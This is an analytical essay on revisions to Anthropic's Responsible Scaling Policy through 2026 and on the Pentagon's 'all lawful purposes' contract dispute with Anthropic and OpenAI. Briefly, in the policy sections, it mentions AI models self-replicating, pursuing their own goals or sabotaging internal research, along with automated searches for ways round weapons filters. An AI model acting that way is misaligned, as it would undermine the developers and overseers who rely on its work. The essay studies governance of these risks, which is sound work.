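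Since version 2.0, the levels have described only safeguards. Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Separate capability thresholds determine which standards a model needs. Under version 2.2, for example, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher needed the ASL-3 security standard but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

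Version 2.0 also changed the consequences of some triggers. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help needed ASL-3 safeguards. That ability became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the ability did not justify ASL-3 at the level it had first considered.

Another edit made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This rule led to the first use of ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons, so it applied the safeguards without finding that the model had reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same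 day, stayed at ASL-2.

Some of the edits followed breaches of the old wording. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval to six months, a deadline the late tests would have met.

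Anthropic said the breaches posed minimal risk and that the short interval had favoured frequent testing over better testing. A three-day delay plausibly did pose minimal risk, but Anthropic itself decided both that the breach was minor and that the deadline should move.

Version 2.1 removed another obligation less than two months before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have had to define ASL-4 tests before or alongside its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic said it dropped this promise because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Version 2.1 described more advanced thresholds, and Anthropic still had to check that Opus 4 was below them, but the new version left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

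### How the thresholds changed

| Hazard | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for people with basic training | "Significantly help" them make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same, but only for chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The same as February |
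| Weapons help for experts | "Substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Replace scarce world-leading specialists, where the damage could match or exceed that of COVID-19 |
| AI research, lower threshold | "Fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | None | None |
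| AI research, upper threshold | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had taken off its main list a year earlier. The threshold for expert weapons work then became stricter in one respect, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count. It also became looser in another, because a model now has to replace a rare specialist, not merely help a team.

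The lower AI research threshold was becoming hard to apply when Anthropic removed it in version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, the company had said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Under version 2.2, any model above the threshold had needed a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

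Much of that work continued under another heading. Version 3.0 has a category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in more than 60 pages that this risk is low. The category's name changed from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but its definition stayed the same.

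Anthropic took three attempts to define the upper AI research threshold. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether AI had to double researchers' productivity or double overall progress. Anthropic chose overall progress, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the results. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold improvement in total. A year at double the pace brings two normal years of progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

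Version 3.4 also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without them. AI has then doubled the rate compared with a world without such tools, but Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that.

### Which insiders the security standard covers

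The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights against thieves such as criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. A footnote limits which employees are included. Anthropic changed that footnote in version 2.2 of the policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under the standard.

- Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".
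- Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access, not skill. It covers any insider who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. An engineer who can ask for two hours on such a system is a sophisticated insider, even with no espionage experience. Under version 2.1, the controls had to protect against that engineer unless a foreign state was behind the theft.

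Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main weapons danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, is more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that employees added little risk because few of them could steal the weights. For AI research, Anthropic worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, a risk that does not depend on theft.

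Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. He added that outsiders did not know how many employees had the access in question, and that the share might be large.

The low number of potential thieves does not limit the number of eventual users, which is a weakness in Anthropic's argument about numbers. An employee who steals the weights can publish them, giving many people a model whose safeguards they can remove. The company may be right that this is unlikely.

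No employee is publicly known to have stolen Claude's weights, so the two wordings cannot be tested against a real theft. The release of Opus 4 allows a partial test. If Anthropic already met the version 2.1 standard, the edit changed nothing. If it did not, the old text would have required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or, failing that, deleting the weights, so the edit would have spared Anthropic extra security work or a delay. Anthropic has not published enough about its controls for outsiders to tell which is true.

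### What version 3.0 turned into recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks all leading developers should do. It says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the measures in the second group "unilaterally".

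| Hazard | Required of Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan, version 3.0 | Recommended to the industry, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 deployment and security | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that users and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Weapons help for experts | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers | Protections that also hold against well-resourced attackers |
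| Greatly accelerated AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests, reports with outside review | The same protection against states; safeguards against every insider, including the chief executive |

The first row, which covers safeguards Anthropic had already built, changed least. In the other two rows, protection against the strongest attackers moved from Anthropic's obligations to its recommendations. In the last row, Anthropic also now recommends protection against employees with "maximal levels of access", a broader group than the one it had excluded from ASL-3 nine months earlier, but it does not promise that protection.

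The unconditional duty to pause went too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The present policy requires a delay only in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which means models that cross the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
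- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model while a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. Neither condition applies, so the policy allows Anthropic to continue. If its main justification is that its model adds little to the danger others already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk assessment, rather than the chief executive alone, and Anthropic must publish its view of the competition.

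### Was the old commitment unconditional?

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite on 24 February, during a separate dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. The first reason it gave was that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

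Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity", the phrase Chayes and Chayes used for treaties whose language conceals a disagreement. In Anthropic's case, the threshold was fairly clear, but the company lacked a reliable way to measure whether a model had reached it, so better drafting would have helped little.

The other reasons were political and practical. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest standards, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but said it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit.

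Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had earlier promoted such "if-then" commitments, defended the rewrite by arguing that rigid thresholds had worked badly. The policy's history partly supports his view. The three-month testing deadline led to hurried tests, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need it. But the Opus 4 case also counts against his view, because the threshold led to strong safeguards even though Anthropic was unsure the model had crossed it. Anthropic also says the old policy pushed it to build better filters for weapons-related requests, at a reasonable cost.

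Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the original commitment as unconditional and should not abandon it when it was about to become difficult to keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the first policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready.

Version 1.0 of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By version 2.1, a footnote said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 nevertheless describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers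 would do the same".

The critics are right about the impression the policy gave, since few people outside the company would have looked for the exception in footnote 17. The rewrite made that exception prominent, but it also changed the default. Previously, the safeguards applied unless Anthropic found that a competitor was behaving dangerously. Now a duty to delay applies only if Anthropic finds that competitors are far behind or behaving well. Anthropic may therefore proceed when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually is, whereas the old wording favoured waiting. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals set the pace, had "not yet arisen".

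### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced the dropped requirements with two kinds of publication. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but publishes its progress on them.

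GovAI thought this improved transparency, but noted that Anthropic still reports on itself and that other developers may respond by weakening their own commitments.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons requests had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic revised its February verdict on ordinary chemical and biological weapons but still rated the risk no higher than "low".

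The gap must have begun by September 2025, eleven months before August 2026, when version 2.2 was in force. Both versions required ASL-3 protections, though since version 2.0 Anthropic could use access controls and monitoring instead of the full public safeguards for trusted users and internal testing. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which reduces the danger. Neither wording prevented the lapse, because nobody at the company knew the filters were off. The newer version may have done more to make the lapse public, because Risk Reports must cover such departures.

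Outside review has also had some effect. METR (2026), the evaluation group, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to update the public text in line with the changes discussed in METR's revised review. Anthropic sought this review before the policy required one. The policy requires outside review only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

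Anthropic can more easily miss the Roadmap's goals without consequence, but it has met some. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its weapons filters. The target was for the system to match or beat the outside researchers in Anthropic's reward programme.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

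On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold. Zinner (2026) found the statement in an amended prospectus, but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based the statement on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold.

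The decision had been close for months. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the threshold might already have been crossed by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The later wording probably made Anthropic act sooner. The threshold in version 3.0 was whether "a model could" compress two years of progress into one, and no released model had done so. Under version 3.4, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so a forecast is enough. Waiting for measurements would mean deciding after the faster research had happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence and has not named the models it has in mind.

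Crossing the threshold has much lighter consequences than it would have had in 2025. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security to train a model above the threshold, unless Anthropic invoked the footnote about competitors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue its security research, logging and testing plans. The duty to delay probably does not apply, because OpenAI and Google are too close for Anthropic to have "clear evidence" of a lead.

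Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself, and described first steps the company was taking voluntarily (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that the wait might get longer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

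Public pressure may have contributed to the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost of waiting.

Under version 2.2, a pause would have lasted until the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause but sets no condition for ending the pause. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can shorten the 14-day wait or resume releases without amending its policy.

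## Military contracts and the phrase “all lawful purposes”

When armed forces buy AI, the contract is often the main text that limits what they may do with it. The EU AI Act exempts purely military systems, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the US federal government. An AI company can ban military uses in its policy for all customers, or negotiate limits with one customer. Since 2024 OpenAI and Google have dropped general bans, and in 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over two negotiated limits.

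### The end of the general bans

In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its usage policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses with a broad rule against harming people, which still mentioned weapons. The company said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission.

In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes the weapons pledge, which covered technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Two Google executives justified the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

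OpenAI's edit narrowed the ban, although the company presented it partly as a simplification. The new wording does not clearly cover software that plans an army's fuel deliveries, which the old wording prohibited. But the old ban had a large gap. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon was already using OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft, which had licensed the technology and did not apply OpenAI's policy.

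### Two limits and a deadline

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem, and it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

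In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on killing without human control and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

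The two sides also argued over the phrase "as appropriate". The Pentagon offered to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon ignore the restrictions. There can be a good reason to omit an override, since an enemy might use it, but the Pentagon alone would have decided when such a reason existed.

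Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If so, the complaint was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

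On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

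### What the law already allows

The Pentagon said it had no intention of spying on Americans unlawfully. The disagreement was about surveillance that is lawful.

Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, which websites they visit and how they spend their money. An agency could buy such records on five million Americans and ask a model to list those who attended two particular protests, then estimate each person's loyalty to the government. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, concludes that the government may generally analyse purchased data as it likes. It identifies certain phone location records as the main exception. In the past, the work of reading so much material protected people better than the law did, and AI removes most of that work.

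Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reported that Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on bulk collection of Americans' public information, including data bought from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused. The phrase "all lawful purposes" allows such collection wherever it is legal. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, says this was the final sticking point. By then Anthropic had offered to allow some intelligence work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the Pentagon had offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate".

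The gap is wider for weapons because the main rule is the Pentagon's own, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term.

A principled argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected legislators should decide what the military may do, and a company that dislikes the law can lobby to change it. This argument is stronger for surveillance, which Congress has regulated, than for autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon itself writes most of the rules it promises to follow.

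### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI described three "red lines" of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Critics pointed out that the published wording did not rule out analyzing purchased data. Altman then asked Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI announced additional language on 2 March.

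| Point | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
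| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not excluded in the published text | No use without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | May not "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No change announced |

Axios reported that the two sides had not formally signed the new language when it became public. Altman admitted OpenAI should not have rushed the original deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

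The word "unconstrained" in the first version excludes very little, because monitoring under a written purpose and an official's approval is constrained even if it covers millions of people. The clause also protects only "private information", which might not include records that anyone can buy. The "authorities" it refers to include an executive order, which a president can amend, and Pentagon directives, which the Pentagon can amend, so the government could loosen the limit without renegotiating the contract.

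The word "intentionally" in the amendment excludes information about Americans that the government collects while looking for something else. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of tapping an undersea cable for terrorists' messages and collecting data on millions of Americans in the process. The agency may keep that data and search it for a particular person. Using a model to sort the intercepted traffic would probably not breach the amendment, because the agency is targeting foreigners. A later search for a named American is harder to describe as unintentional. The evidence of intent would be in the agency's own files, and a change in surveillance rules could affect which collection counts as incidental.

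The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may mean only that the ban agrees with the law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the ban adds nothing. The amendment's next sentence supports the first reading because it mentions purchased data, which the government may lawfully analyse.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. He then described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer could get around it. FISA gives "surveillance" a technical meaning that does not cover analysing purchased records. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might not count as either. The sentence on purchased data is also worded only as what "the Department understands"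 the limit to prohibit.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law and "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon dropped its policy on human judgement, the contract might still require testing but no longer require human control. Even the current directive may not trigger the human control requirement, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" need not mean human control of each attack.

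The different texts would treat some possible uses as follows:

| Use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score five million Americans for loyalty, using purchased data | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Search the same data once for people who attended a protest | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Disputed |
| Let a drone choose and attack people without human approval | Banned | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control | The same |

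In each case the Pentagon would decide first whether its use was lawful. Altman said it was not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also said the company would refuse unconstitutional orders. He told questioners he worried about a future dispute over what was legal.

Government lawyers have stretched the meaning of "lawful" before. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president could authorise the mass collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Officials who objected threatened to resign, and Congress eventually ended the programme. While that advice stood, the government could have argued that an "all lawful purposes" contract covered the programme. A contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have given the supplier a reason to refuse that did not depend on the government's reading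 of the law.

### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI argues that critics pay too much attention to the contract's wording. It provides the models only through the cloud, controls the "safety stack" of filters and classifiers around them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says these arrangements let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that other companies rely mainly on usage policies. It also says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not provide. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

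Judge Lin's findings about Anthropic support part of this argument. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude to compile profiles of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

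But a drone can take instructions from a model in the cloud, just as it can from a distant pilot, so the cloud-only rule is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests. The lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted also doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive operations.

A more basic problem is that the contract has to permit the safeguards. If the Pentagon has bought a model for all lawful purposes, a filter that blocks a lawful search of purchased data might break the contract. Mowshowitz reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed this. An explicit ban would make it clear that the supplier may build a filter to enforce it. The March amendment therefore strengthened OpenAI's technical safeguards as well as its legal position, even if Carson's loopholes remain.

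The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines the models for national security work as having "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

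### The supply chain designation

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. His earlier post had also told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael counted Anthropic's request for stricter wording as part of the risk, which he wrote had grown when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

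Anthropic sued under two statutes in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The statute in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model while calling the company a threat. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

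The federal appeals court in Washington considered a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

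On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the proceedings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. No decision on the request is known.

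Neither ruling settles what "all lawful purposes" means or whether a supplier may enforce stricter limits. But the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its work, and its move to other companies' models was already well advanced (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply AI for classified networks. A senior State Department official said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If that is accurate, the Pentagon later gave OpenAI a limit on purchased data that it had refused Anthropic. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or thought the amended wording would restrict it little.

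### What outsiders cannot check

In March, The Intercept (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. The outlet later obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit, many heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February agreement. That section might show whether OpenAI may block lawful uses, or who settles disagreements. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements. OpenAI insists that its red lines are in the signed contract.

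The promise about intelligence agencies is also hard to assess. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (Poulson) reports that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare command, when it announced the exclusion of the NSA. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the announcement. But one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and outsiders cannot see how the two divide the work.

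Even less is public about how the military uses the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, after Hegseth's ban, US forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. If officers approved each target, this use was within both Anthropic's limits and the terms OpenAI had published, though OpenAI's pre-2024 policy would have banned such use of its own models. If nobody approved the targets, Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would have applied. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.
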